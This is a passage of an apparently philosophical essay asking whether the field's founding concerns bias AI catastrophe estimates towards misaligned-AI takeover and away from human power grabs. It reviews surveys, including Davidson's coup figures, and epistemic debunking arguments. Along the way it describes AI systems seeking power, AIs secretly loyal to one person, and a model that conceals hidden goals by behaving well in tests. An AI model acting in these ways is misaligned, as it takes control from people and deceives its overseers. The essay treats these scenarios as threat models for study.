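# Whether the Origins of AI Takeover Estimates Are a Reason to Doubt Them

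## The estimates and the charge that their origins explain them

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. People in the field call this estimate p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and says there is no scientific way to calculate the odds.

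An estimate usually rests on a view about how the disaster would happen. Most discussion in the field concerns AI systems that pursue their own goals and take control away from people. People who use AI to attack others or seize power get less attention, and many published estimates follow the same pattern. Some critics think this pattern owes more to the field's history than to evidence. They say that the founders, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, worried about machines escaping human control, that the people who joined them shared this worry, and that it still shapes today's estimates. This raises the factual question of whether the estimates did come about in this way, and the philosophical question of whether it should matter if they did.

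### Three kinds of catastrophe

An AI system is misaligned if its goals conflict with those of the people who build or use it. In an *AI takeover*, misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the usual argument for expecting a takeover: some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those develop misaligned goals, and some of the misaligned systems seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and leave humans without it.

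Estimates of AI takeover and of human extinction are not interchangeable, even when the same person gives both, because a takeover need not kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as misaligned AIs that no human group controls seizing effectively all power, except through trades they honor. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, in expectation, and would cause human extinction about a quarter of the time.

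*Misuse* covers cases where AI does what someone wants and that person wants to cause harm. The same 2023 review quotes the British government's definition for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which a bad actor uses new AI capabilities in biological or cyber-attacks, to develop dangerous technologies, or to interfere with critical systems.

*Power concentration* also has people behind it, but here a person or small group uses AI to gain extreme and lasting power over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A small group might use an AI workforce to seize a government, for instance through a military whose automated weapons obey one person. It might grow so rich that governments no longer matter, or it might control what everyone else hears and so prevent any organised resistance. Hadshar wrote the profile for 80,000 Hours, a careers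 advice organisation, and describes it in the announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, as an interim overview and not a consensus view.

These categories overlap. Tom Davidson, who researches coups at the Forethought institute, gives an example in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. A president hands the army over to AI systems, believing they are loyal, and uses them to abolish every check on presidential power. The systems are secretly misaligned, and they eventually remove the president too. This is a power concentration followed by a takeover, so anyone who has to count it under one category must decide which of the two failures to blame.

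### A probability, a share and a rank

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover this century, a 3% chance of catastrophic power concentration and a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse, and treats the three as mutually exclusive. The total is 15%, and takeover's *risk share* is two thirds because it makes up 10 of the 15 points. If the same person then reads about dictators and bioweapons and doubles the two smaller figures, the total rises to 20% and takeover's risk share falls to half, although its probability is still 10%.

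An estimate is *takeover-weighted* when it assigns the largest share of AI catastrophe risk to takeover. That share may be less than half, and the total risk may be very low. For example, someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand and attributes nearly all of it to takeover has a takeover-weighted estimate.

A *priority ranking* orders problems by how much good a further person or pound would do, which depends on how many people already work on each problem and whether work helps. A small danger that everyone has ignored can therefore rank above a large one that thousands are studying. A ranking with takeover at the top is weak evidence about the share its compilers assign to takeover, unless we know how they weighed the other factors.

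### Figures that divide the risk

Most published numbers are totals and say nothing about shares. An early exception dates from August 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and received 75 replies. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how probable each of these was as the explanation:

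- a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*;
- several AIs, which their makers have accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humanity dies out or loses all influence over its future;
- AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence;
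- people fight a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without AI;
- people deliberately misuse AI outside such a war;
- something else happens.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "something else" had the highest median, 20%. The median total for the three misalignment scenarios, the first three on the list, was 50%. This total can be higher than the sum of the three scenarios' medians, which is at most 37.5%, because medians do not necessarily add up. For example, if three people each assign 50% to a different misalignment scenario and nothing to the other two, the median for each scenario is zero, but the median total is 50%.

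The survey responses favour no single scenario, but they lean towards misalignment when the scenarios are grouped. Using the 50% given to misalignment as a takeover-weighted estimate from 2020 has two difficulties. First, the scenario of easily measured targets ends with people losing *some* influence, which may fall short of a takeover. Second, three of the six options concern misalignment, so a respondent with no opinion who spread the probability evenly would also have put 50% on it. None of the options concerns a small group that uses AI to rule, so anyone who feared that had to file it under misuse or "something else".

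The researchers' answers varied. For every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more, and for the *Superintelligence* scenario the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The researchers were also unsure of their answers, with a median self-rated certainty of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose the five scenarios because earlier discussion had made them prominent, so the field's early interests helped set the options before anyone gave an estimate. That seems to me the biggest difficulty for anyone who wants to use the survey against the critics.

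*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns that its scenarios may overlap and that readers should treat the results only as signposts. It also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. They may have done so only because other disasters had come to seem likely to happen first. Still, not all of these researchers had kept the view they had when they entered the field.

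The survey also shows that a large share of the risk can still be a small probability. The researchers put half of the risk on misalignment, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, they gave a median chance of only about 10% that AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 5% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, which is a rough estimate but the right order of magnitude.

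A more recent division comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humanity to stop will want to eliminate it. If they do not eliminate it, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential: partly misaligned AIs, AIs loyal to an abhorrent regime, a bioweapon or a nuclear war. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so the total is 44%, and the hostile AIs account for 20 of the 44 points, or about 45%. The other 24 points cover several causes, and a single one of them would need more than 20 to overtake the hostile AIs, so Alexander's estimate is almost certainly takeover-weighted.

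In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, ran the newest survey of the field's leaders. They questioned people who were due to attend, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median probability these respondents gave for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI or separate rule by AIs from other routes to these outcomes, so the answers alone do not show how much of the probability respondents assigned to AI takeover.

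The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems than they do now, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, meaning scenarios such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored highest, with a mean of +0.78; 43 of the 59 answered "more" or "much more". Misaligned AI takeover had a mean of −0.14, and this slight lean towards less came almost entirely from respondents who expect artificial general intelligence after 2032. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

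Someone could think that AI takeover makes up most of the risk and still want more work on human power grabs, because they think AI takeover already has most of the staff. The result therefore doesn't show that respondents considered human power grabs the likelier disaster. Critics of the survey added that some respondents probably pictured a fixed budget and others a growing one, and that the organisers had put memos urging more attention to human takeover on the reading list. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the matter long before. Either way, the founders' worries, however much they shaped the field, did not stop a good number of its leaders from wanting more work on a different danger.

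Davidson's figures are useful because they cover probability, importance and priority together. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave roughly the same figure for AI takeover. Davidson thought it fairly likely that a handful of companies will build the strongest systems, and that the people in charge of them will want somewhat more power. Davidson considered two further steps less likely than not. Somebody must decide to do something egregious, such as training AIs to be secretly loyal to one person, and the scheme must then work. Davidson gave each step about 40%, which makes 16% for both, and treated that as in the same rough range as 10%. Davidson then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from a head of state.

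Davidson, then, considers AI-enabled coups and AI takeover equally likely. He ranked coups second to takeover in importance but first in the value of extra work, because so few people study them. *AI-enabled coups*, the post in which he introduced a report on the subject written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, similarly describes coups as comparable in importance to takeover and much more neglected.

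The comparison is uneven, though, because a coup in one country is a smaller event than the loss of control over humanity. Hadshar notes that seizing one government would not automatically amount to extreme power concentration, since no single government makes all the important decisions. If only some American coups would lead to lasting power over everyone else, the 10% for coups implies less than 10% for power concentration by that route. Coups elsewhere, and routes that need no coup, would raise the total. Davidson did not give a number for power concentration as a whole, so his estimates don't show which danger has the larger share.

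The last item is a ranking by 80,000 Hours, whose list of pressing world problems has misaligned, power-seeking AI first and extreme power concentration second. The organisation puts catastrophic AI misuse under "emerging priorities". Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that AI risk had held the top place since 2016, but that the organisation's profile of it had mainly concerned AI with goals opposed to human interests. In June 2025 the organisation added AI-enabled power grabs near the top, and said that working on them might be even more important than working on takeover, though it was unsure how likely or severe they were.

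The criteria are scale, neglectedness and solvability, so ranking first does not mean having the largest share. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000, while Hadshar knows of a few dozen working on AI-enabled power concentration. Power concentration is therefore more neglected, so the organisation must judge takeover larger or more solvable to rank it first. The same guide calls loss of control "perhaps the greatest risk of all", which suggests that it judges takeover larger. The ranking favours takeover in its order, and probably in the judgement behind it, but it contains no share that anyone could check.

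These sources also overlap. 80,000 Hours says it draws mainly on researchers and advisers who work on effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), AI and existential risk. It names Forethought, Davidson's employer, among them. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration and co-wrote the coups report. Treating the estimates as independent therefore counts some people's opinions more than once.

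### How an origin can count against a belief

A damp patch appears on a bedroom wall, and the owner calls in a roofer. The roofer estimates a 70% chance that the roof is the cause, a 20% chance that it is a leaking pipe, and a 10% chance that it is moisture rising from the ground. The owner then learns that the roofer, whose firm only repairs roofs, went up a ladder but never looked at the pipes.

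The owner has a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of how it was formed. It *undercuts* the roof theory by removing the support that the roofer's opinion gave it, since she would probably have blamed the roof whatever the cause. It gives no reason to think the roof is sound. *Rebutting* the theory would take evidence that it is false, such as a dry loft after heavy rain. An owner who concluded that the roof must be fine merely because a roofer blamed it would commit the *genetic fallacy*.

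Suppose the owner rings ten of the roofer's former customers. The roofer blamed the roof in nine of the ten houses, and later repairs proved her right in only four. This is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well someone has judged the evidence. It gives the owner a reason to trust the 70% estimate less, and some idea of how much less, even though it doesn't concern the damp wall itself. If the owner knew only that she was a roofer, the owner could tell which way to adjust the estimate but not by how much.

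Suppose the roofer came down the ladder with a photograph of a cracked tile. Her reasons for climbing up don't affect whether the tile is cracked, and a builder with nothing to gain from roof repairs could look at the picture and agree. An owner who discarded the photograph along with the 70% would lose good evidence. The wall is still wet, and a leaking roof may still be a likely explanation, even though the owner has lost confidence in how the roofer divided the blame.

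### The charge in four steps

The critics' complaint about AI risk estimates has the same shape as the owner's complaint about the roofer. In steps, it runs:

1. The concerns of the field's founders, and the early focus that those concerns produced, caused the takeover weighting in today's estimates.
2. That cause does not track the true distribution of AI risk. It would have pushed estimates towards takeover whether or not takeover was the largest part of the risk.
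3. No adequate independent support for the weighting exists.
4. So confidence in the weighting should fall.

The historical claim in (1) starts from uncontroversial facts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety paradigm to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* follows its central ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) records that the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work in the field, gives as its main reason for existing that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. But (1) is a claim about what causes people's current estimates, and a founder's influence on a field's vocabulary does not establish that. A researcher could enter the field because of Bostrom's book and reach an estimate for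 quite different reasons.

Much of the dispute depends on (2). The founders may have chosen to focus on takeover because they had good reasons to think it the gravest danger. If so, their influence would have passed on those reasons, and the origin story would count in favour of the weighting. The charge succeeds only if the founding focus is an *irrelevant influence*, a factor that shaped the belief but has no bearing on whether it is true, much as the roofer's trade has no bearing on where the water came in.

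The word "adequate" in (3) matters because the weighting does have *some* arguments behind it. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a corporate coup is unlikely because the chief executive would need accomplices among the staff who align the AI and the staff who guard it, and such conspiracies are rare and hard to keep up. Davidson finds coups more plausible because many people want power and AI development will by default put a great deal of it into a few hands. Both arguments are about the world, so a reader can assess them without knowing who first worried about what. A defender of the charge has to reply that such arguments are too weak to justify the weighting, or that the suspect history determined which arguments people developed and which they neglected. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives the second reply some support, since it suggests that the field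 may have shed some of academia's strengths as well as its baggage by building its own intellectual ecosystem.

The conclusion, (4), is only about how the risks are weighted, and (1) to (3) would not support the further claim that takeover is unlikely. The person who put 10% on takeover, 3% on power concentration and 2% on misuse could accept the whole charge and double the two smaller figures, which would lower takeover's share of the total risk from two thirds to half. Cutting takeover to 5% and leaving the others alone would also lower it to half. The total risk would be 20% after the first revision and 10% after the second. The charge gives no reason to prefer one revision to the other, and somebody who makes the first keeps the same estimate for takeover but ends up more worried about AI than before.

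## When a belief would be held whether or not it were true

The second step of the charge is that the founders' concerns would have pushed estimates towards takeover regardless of how risk was really distributed. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when such an origin should make someone give up a belief. The simplest tests are far too strong, and one of them would rule out every forecast.

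### Harmless origins and damaging ones

Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry was quick to mention this when other countries considered bans. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives this as an example of the genetic fallacy, a term he credits to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. The evidence that smoking causes cancer doesn't depend on anyone's politics, and scientists would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

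Boudry's contrasting example is the Ouija board. People at a séance rest their hands on a glass, which slides from letter to letter and spells out messages that seem to come from the dead. The participants are moving the glass themselves, with muscle movements too small for them to notice. This explanation doesn't prove that there are no ghosts, but it leaves the participants with no evidence for them, because the messages were all they had.

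Boudry concludes that a belief's history is irrelevant only if the belief has rock-solid independent justification. That seems too strict, because independent evidence comes in degrees, and a moderate amount should make the history matter less without making it irrelevant. The arguments for expecting an AI takeover are much weaker than the proof that there is no largest prime number, another of Boudry's examples, but much better than messages from a sliding glass. So the origin of the estimates should probably count for something.

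To cast doubt on a belief, a critic must show more than that it has an accidental origin. The critic also needs a premise that links the origin to error. Egeland (2022) points out in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that you would think the earth was flat if flat-earthers had raised you, and this is no reason to doubt that it is round. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* gives two cases in which you seem to remember eating a durian, a tropical fruit, for breakfast. In one, a friend tells you that she watched you eat it. In the other, she tells you that she watched you take a drug that reliably produces vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. You learn what caused your memory in both cases, but only the drug gives you a reason to drop the belief, because you know that it produces the memory in people who have eaten no durian.

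In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay on the website of his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that the fear of our own technology rising up to destroy us is "deeply coded into our culture". His examples are the Prometheus myth, *Frankenstein* and the *Terminator* films. Even if people worry about AI because they grew up with these stories, that alone would not show that the worry is mistaken. Andreessen says that the presumed evolutionary purpose of the myth is to make people take the risks of new technology seriously, and he grants that fire can burn down cities, so a fear with that history would have some connection to real danger.

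He does suggest, as a linking premise, that the mythology ignores the benefits of technology and stirs up emotion in place of analysis. To support this, he would have to show that people fear harmless inventions about as much as dangerous ones. A list of inventions that frightened people and then proved safe can't show that, because it leaves out the cases in which the fear was justified.

Andreessen also writes that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn people's motives, and he goes on to argue that AI is code, that it isn't alive, and that it therefore has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. This is an attempt at rebuttal, and it would be just as good or bad an argument if nobody had ever heard of Prometheus. (It isn't a very good one. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still plays to win.)

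### Blocking and undermining

An explanation of why somebody believes something can also be a good reason to believe it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. Since Owen is usually a boy's name, the memory both causes and justifies the belief. A debunking explanation has to undermine the belief instead, and White distinguishes two ways it can do this.

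A *blocking* debunker shows that the belief never had any justification, because its source was no reason to believe it. Wishful thinking is the usual example. An *undermining* debunker removes justification the belief once had. The owner of the damp wall had good reason to trust the roofer until she learned the roofer had never looked at the pipes.

Blocking and undermining place different demands on a critic of AI forecasts. To block the weight forecasters give to takeover, the critic has to show that they never had a good reason for it, which is hard to establish about several hundred strangers. To undermine it, the critic needs only some new piece of information. Suppose a newcomer reads a survey of experts and adopts its median answers. If she later learns that most of the experts joined the field because they were already worried about takeover, she may have to rely on the survey less,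 although she was right to rely on it before. The four-step charge is an undermining one, since it says that confidence should *fall*.

Egeland also allows that a person can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. For example, a researcher might be able to recite every argument for expecting a takeover, but hold their estimate because everyone at the office shares it, and keep it even if someone refuted all the arguments. Even if the arguments were excellent, they wouldn't justify this researcher's estimate, and it would be a mistake to count the estimate as further evidence that the arguments are good.

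### Would the belief survive if it were false?

People often dismiss an opinion by saying that the person would have held it anyway. White states this as a condition called *Insensitivity*: if p were false, I would still believe p. *Truth Sensitivity* is the principle that someone who discovers this about one of their beliefs is no longer justified in holding it.

A belief is insensitive if the believer would still hold it even if it were false. This is easy to confuse with whether she would hold it if her life had been different. A researcher may know that she would never have thought about AI takeover if a friend hadn't lent her Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She can't yet tell from this whether she would still be worried if takeover were a small risk, because she might have read the book by chance and then checked its claims carefully.

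White objects that Truth Sensitivity, though it sounds like common sense, would leave every belief anyone has unjustified. His argument uses an odd statement of the form "p, or I don't believe p". Suppose a man believes the library is open.

1. From this he infers that *either the library is open or he doesn't believe that it is open*. The inference is trivial, since the first half of the statement is what he already believes.
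2. The either-or statement is false in only one situation, in which the library is shut and he believes that it is open.
3. In that situation he would still believe that the library was open, so he would still draw the inference and believe the either-or statement.
4. His belief in the either-or statement is therefore insensitive, and he can work this out without leaving his chair. By Truth Sensitivity, he isn't justified in holding it.
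5. But anyone who is justified in believing that the library is open is also justified in believing something that so obviously follows from it. So he isn't justified in believing that the library is open.

The same steps work for any belief at all, which is a good reason to reject the principle.

The jury case, which Egeland quotes from White, makes the same point without the logical trick. Jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match, and they conclude that the defendant is guilty. But one could always imagine a conspiracy in which the real culprits planted all of this evidence. If that had happened, the jurors would have the same evidence and would still reject the conspiracy story. Truth Sensitivity therefore implies that they aren't justified in rejecting it. Since a framed defendant isn't guilty, it also implies that they aren't justified in believing the defendant guilty,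 however good the evidence.

Both arguments assume that justification passes from a belief to its obvious consequences. A defender of Truth Sensitivity could deny this, but would then have to accept that the jurors are justified in saying that the defendant did it and not in saying that nobody framed him for something he didn't do. *The Archimedean Urge* (Srinivasan 2015) makes a related point. If I were a brain in a vat, fed false experiences, I would still believe that I wasn't one. Somebody who makes sensitivity a condition of knowledge therefore seems committed to saying that we know almost nothing, which most people who use debunking arguments don't want to say.

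Truth Sensitivity would also count against both sides of the AI debate. A developer might believe that a new model has no hidden goals because it has behaved well in every test. If the model had hidden goals and were skilled at concealing them, it would have behaved just as well, and the developer would still believe it had none. A critic who uses the principle against people who fear a takeover would have to give up many reassuring beliefs too.

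The owner was still right to discount the roofer's opinion, because the roofer would have blamed the roof anyway. This case differs from the jury's in how the belief could have been false. The jurors would be wrong only if something very unlikely had happened, such as a perfect conspiracy, because in nearly all the ordinary ways of being innocent the defendant would have left no fingerprints or DNA. The roofer would have blamed the roof even if the cause had been a pipe, damp ground or a blocked gutter, all of which are common. Since a single far-fetched case doesn't show much, how much we should doubt a belief depends on whether it would have survived in the realistic cases where it is false, and on how likely those cases are.

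### Why tomorrow's sunrise is a problem

White also considers a principle called *Explanatory Relevance*, which says that I'm not justified in believing p once I learn that the fact that p plays no part in explaining why I believe it. This principle accounts well for many ordinary cases. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke describe a woman called Nysha who reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then learns that the book's author had never been to Namibia, read about it or spoken to anyone who had been there, and was making things up. There may well be monarchs in Namibia, but they don't explain why the book said so, and Nysha should stop believing it on the book's authority.

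Beliefs about the future are a problem for Explanatory Relevance. I believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain my belief, because causes don't work backwards. Explanatory Relevance therefore implies that I should give the belief up. Egeland reports two objections of this sort from the philosopher Shaun Nichols. The first is that my belief that I'll go to work at eight tomorrow comes entirely from my present intentions and expectations, and is no less justified for that. The second concerns beliefs that are justified but false. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. There is no such fluid, so it can't have explained his belief, but he could still have had good evidence for it at the time.

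Forecasts of AI takeover are beliefs about the future, so the sunrise problem applies to them. If a takeover happens in 2040, it will have played no part in causing anyone's estimate in 2026. Forecasts that there *won't* be a takeover aren't caused by future events either, and neither are forecasts about coups or engineered pandemics, or even accurate weather forecasts. A critic could correctly say that the belief that there will be a takeover must come from something other than the takeover itself. But if that were a good objection, nobody, including the critic, would be justified in believing anything about the future of AI.

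A forecaster could reply that a risk is a present fact. A loaded die is loaded before anyone throws it, and its bias explains both why it has landed on six so often and why I expect another six. In the same way, "takeover is the likeliest AI catastrophe" might be a claim about how people now build and control AI systems, and those present facts could help to explain the estimates. I think this reply answers the objection that no forecast could ever pass the test, but it doesn't show that the takeover forecasts do pass. Somebody still has to show that people based their estimates on present conditions and not on inherited worry.

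### What could connect a forecast to the future

*Explanationists* think that debunking works by revealing that an explanatory connection is missing. Their repair of the principle has two parts. Korman and Locke first make it depend on what the believer should recognise. On their general formula, a belief loses the support of its current grounds when the believer isn't entitled to think that a suitable explanatory connection exists. Nysha's belief keeps that support as long as she has reason to trust the book, even if she panics and starts to doubt it for no reason, because she should then stop doubting it. Even without the book's support, she can keep the belief if she has other good grounds for it, such as a photograph from a friend in Namibia.

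The second part, saying what counts as a suitable connection, is harder. One natural proposal is that the belief and the fact share a common cause. The past positions and movements of the earth and sun explain why the sun will rise tomorrow, and they also explain the past sunrises that make me expect it to. My belief and tomorrow's sunrise are connected in this way, although neither causes the other.

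A takeover forecast could be connected to the facts if the present state of AI explains both the forecast and the future takeover. Developers train AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, which may teach the systems to pursue goals that nobody intended. Companies also have commercial reasons to give these systems more freedom and to release them before anyone understands them well. Suppose these conditions will lead to a takeover unless something changes, and researchers expect a takeover because they have studied these conditions. Their forecast would then be connected to the facts much as an engineer's is when she sees cracks in a bridge and predicts that it will collapse.

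But a common cause isn't enough, as another of Korman and Locke's examples shows. Jack learns that someone has fired a proton through a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails, and he immediately believes that there is a streak in the chamber. He then discovers that a mad neuroscientist implanted this habit of thought in him. The neuroscientist knew no physics and just liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". The proton caused both the streak and Jack's belief, but Jack should still give up the belief unless he has some other reason to think that protons leave streaks.

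Someone might become more worried about takeover each time he reads about an impressive new AI model, only because the robot films of his childhood taught him that clever machines turn on their makers. The new models are part of the cause of his worry. If they are also part of the cause of a future takeover, then the worry and the takeover have a common cause, but he is still no better off than Jack. The weak point is the step from "this system is very capable" to "it may try to seize power", which he learned from films. When critics say that the field absorbed its outlook from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the important question is whether these founders were more like the neuroscientist or a physics teacher. A physics teacher also implants the habit of expecting streaks from protons, but gives reasons for it that the pupil can check.

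Korman and Locke conclude that a belief is no longer justified when the believer isn't entitled to think that the facts she treats as reasons for it support it, given everything else she ought to accept. Nysha treats the book's mention of monarchs as her reason. Once she has to accept that the author invented the book's contents, those contents no longer support any belief about Namibia. Someone who believes the sun will rise tomorrow treats past sunrises as reasons, and they support the belief as well as they did before.

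This version separates reasons from facts that only help someone notice a reason. If I see a book on a table, I see it partly because the lights are on, but the lights aren't my reason for thinking the book is there. A founder's influence can work in the same way. If it only led a researcher to look at how AI systems behave, and what she saw is her whole reason for worrying, then the influence doesn't undermine her belief.

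*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* objects that the new principle doesn't satisfactorily explain why such beliefs lose their standing. Korman and Locke accept that it leaves open which facts support which beliefs, and say this is to be expected. This is inconvenient for anyone who hoped to settle the dispute about AI risk by studying the history of people's beliefs. Studying that history can reveal someone's real reasons for a forecast and add facts that make those reasons look worse, but it can't show how well the remaining reasons support the forecast.

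### Do debunking arguments defeat themselves?

Srinivasan argues that debunking arguments tend to defeat themselves when aimed at philosophical judgements. She examines five of them and thinks the most promising is about reliability. According to this argument, we should abandon a judgement if we have strong evidence that our way of forming it could easily have led us to the opposite one, and nothing outweighs that evidence. Philosophical opinions vary with culture and training, so perhaps we should abandon many of them.

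The premise is itself a philosophical opinion, and philosophers disagree about it. Some hold that you can keep a belief despite misleading evidence that you formed it badly. Srinivasan suspects that someone's view on this depends a good deal on whether they studied philosophy at Oxford in the early twenty-first century. If so, the premise has an origin that makes it untrustworthy by its own standard, and the debunker has no right to rely on it. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), she again concludes that using a belief's history to attack its justification is less promising than it first seems.

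One reply is that the argument against the takeover weighting is much narrower than the arguments most at risk of defeating themselves. Machuca's *Global Evolutionary Arguments* examines those arguments, which use evolution to question whether human belief-forming capacities are reliable at all. Anyone who accepts such a conclusion has to question the capacities that led to it. The argument against the weighting concerns one set of forecasts by one group of people. It needs a general premise about when to distrust a source, but that premise is supported by ordinary cases like Nysha's book, which have nothing to do with who founded AI safety.

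Egeland offers another way out by denying that debunking needs a special principle. On this account, a debunker identifies someone's reason for a belief and then argues that the reason is bad, that other evidence defeats it, or that the belief doesn't really rest on it. Nearly everyone agrees that a belief with one of these faults is unjustified. I think this only partly answers Srinivasan. It avoids a disputed general principle, but the debunker must still show that some particular reason is bad, and philosophers may disagree about that too.

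Srinivasan's own concession seems more important to me. She admits that a debunker who can't consistently assert the premise can still point out that *we* accept it, and then the problem lies in our own set of beliefs. Most people would discount a smoking study that a tobacco company paid for. A forecaster who does this already accepts that a source's history can be a reason to trust it less, and can't reject that idea when someone applies it to AI forecasts.

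The critics' backgrounds also shape their opinions. Somebody who thinks power concentration is the larger danger may have spent a career among people who distrust governments and big companies. If being inherited undercuts the weight given to takeover, it undercuts the weight given to power concentration in the same way. A critic who has shown that the takeover weighting is inherited therefore can't replace it with another inherited weighting, although the takeover weighting is no better supported just because the critic's has the same problem.

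### The takeover weighting under each test

If takeover did not make up the largest share of AI catastrophe risk, would people in the field still believe it did? They could be wrong because takeover is less likely than they think, for example if AI systems turn out to be easy to align. Researchers study alignment constantly, so they would have a fair chance of noticing. Some would then lower their estimates, as many respondents in the 2020 survey had already done for the *Superintelligence* scenario.

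But p could also be false because power concentration is more likely than they think. Far fewer people are looking for signs of that, so the field could easily miss them. The field might then keep the weighting even though it was wrong. So estimates of takeover's probability look more sensitive to the facts than estimates of its share, which depend partly on dangers that hardly anyone has studied. This suggests where a mistake would be likely to go unnoticed, but since Truth Sensitivity is false, it doesn't show that the weighting is unjustified.

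The simple form of Explanatory Relevance does not help, because it would require a forecaster to give up the figures for takeover, power concentration and misuse alike, without giving any reason to think the takeover figure is too large compared with the others.

The common-cause version gives different results for different people. Researchers who base their estimates on experiments with current AI systems may well have a suitable connection to the facts. The founders formed their views before those systems existed, so their connection would have to depend on something more general, such as the claim that power helps with almost any goal. If that is true, it could explain both why a misaligned AI would seize control and why the founders expected it to. But power also helps with almost any *human* goal, so the claim alone supports worrying about takeover but not the view that takeover is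 a larger danger than power concentration. To support that view, the founders' successors need a further argument, such as Alexander's that human plotters depend on accomplices and are likely to fail.

The result of Srinivasan's reliability test depends on how one describes the method that produced the estimates. If the method is to adopt the priorities of whichever community one joins, it could easily have produced a different answer, since other communities have other priorities. If the method is to weigh the arguments about AI, it may be much more reliable. Philosophers have no agreed way of choosing between these descriptions, and people on each side will tend to prefer the one that suits them. In any case, as Egeland argues, a belief can be justified even though it could easily have been false. If a mother plans to tell her daughter that storks bring babies but, to her own surprise,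 tells her the truth, the daughter has good reason to believe her.

The test based on reasons seems to me the most useful, because a critic can use it to decide what to ask each forecaster. Suppose two researchers both assign 60% of AI risk to takeover. One does so because nearly everyone at her institute does. If she learns that the institute mostly hired people who already feared takeover, her colleagues' agreement supports her figure much less than she had thought. The other relies on arguments and experiments, which the institute's hiring policy doesn't refute. But he too should ask how he arrived at a *share*. He may have a long list of reasons to expect a takeover and a short list of reasons to expect a human power grab. If he got the 60% by comparing the lengths of the lists, the history matters again, because people have spent far more time adding to the first list than to the second.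 He is then in the same position as the roofer, whose photograph of a cracked tile didn't show that the roof deserved 70% of the blame, since she had never looked at the pipes.

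## When there is independent reason to suspect error

A researcher who learns that her institute mostly hired people who already feared takeover has a problem that the philosopher G. A. Cohen found in his own career. In 1961 Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard equally good for graduate school and chose Oxford, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. (An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of what its words mean, while a synthetic truth, such as "some bachelors own dogs", also depends on how the world is.)

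Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, reports that Cohen found this disturbing. In some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound. Telling him to think harder wouldn't have helped. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, quotes Cohen's account of "nurtured beliefs", which people owe to their upbringing or education but have also examined and decided to keep. His first example was the Marxism of his childhood. He suspected that it was irrational to keep such a belief after realising that a different upbringing would have produced a rival one. A review of Cohen's book in New Left Review calls this strained, since few people would think their beliefs irrational merely because a case they haven't heard might be just as strong.

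Vavova tries to say when a discovery like Cohen's should lower someone's confidence. Her test is whether the person now has evidence of having made a mistake, whereas Insensitivity is about what they would believe if their belief were false.

### Is it only disagreement?

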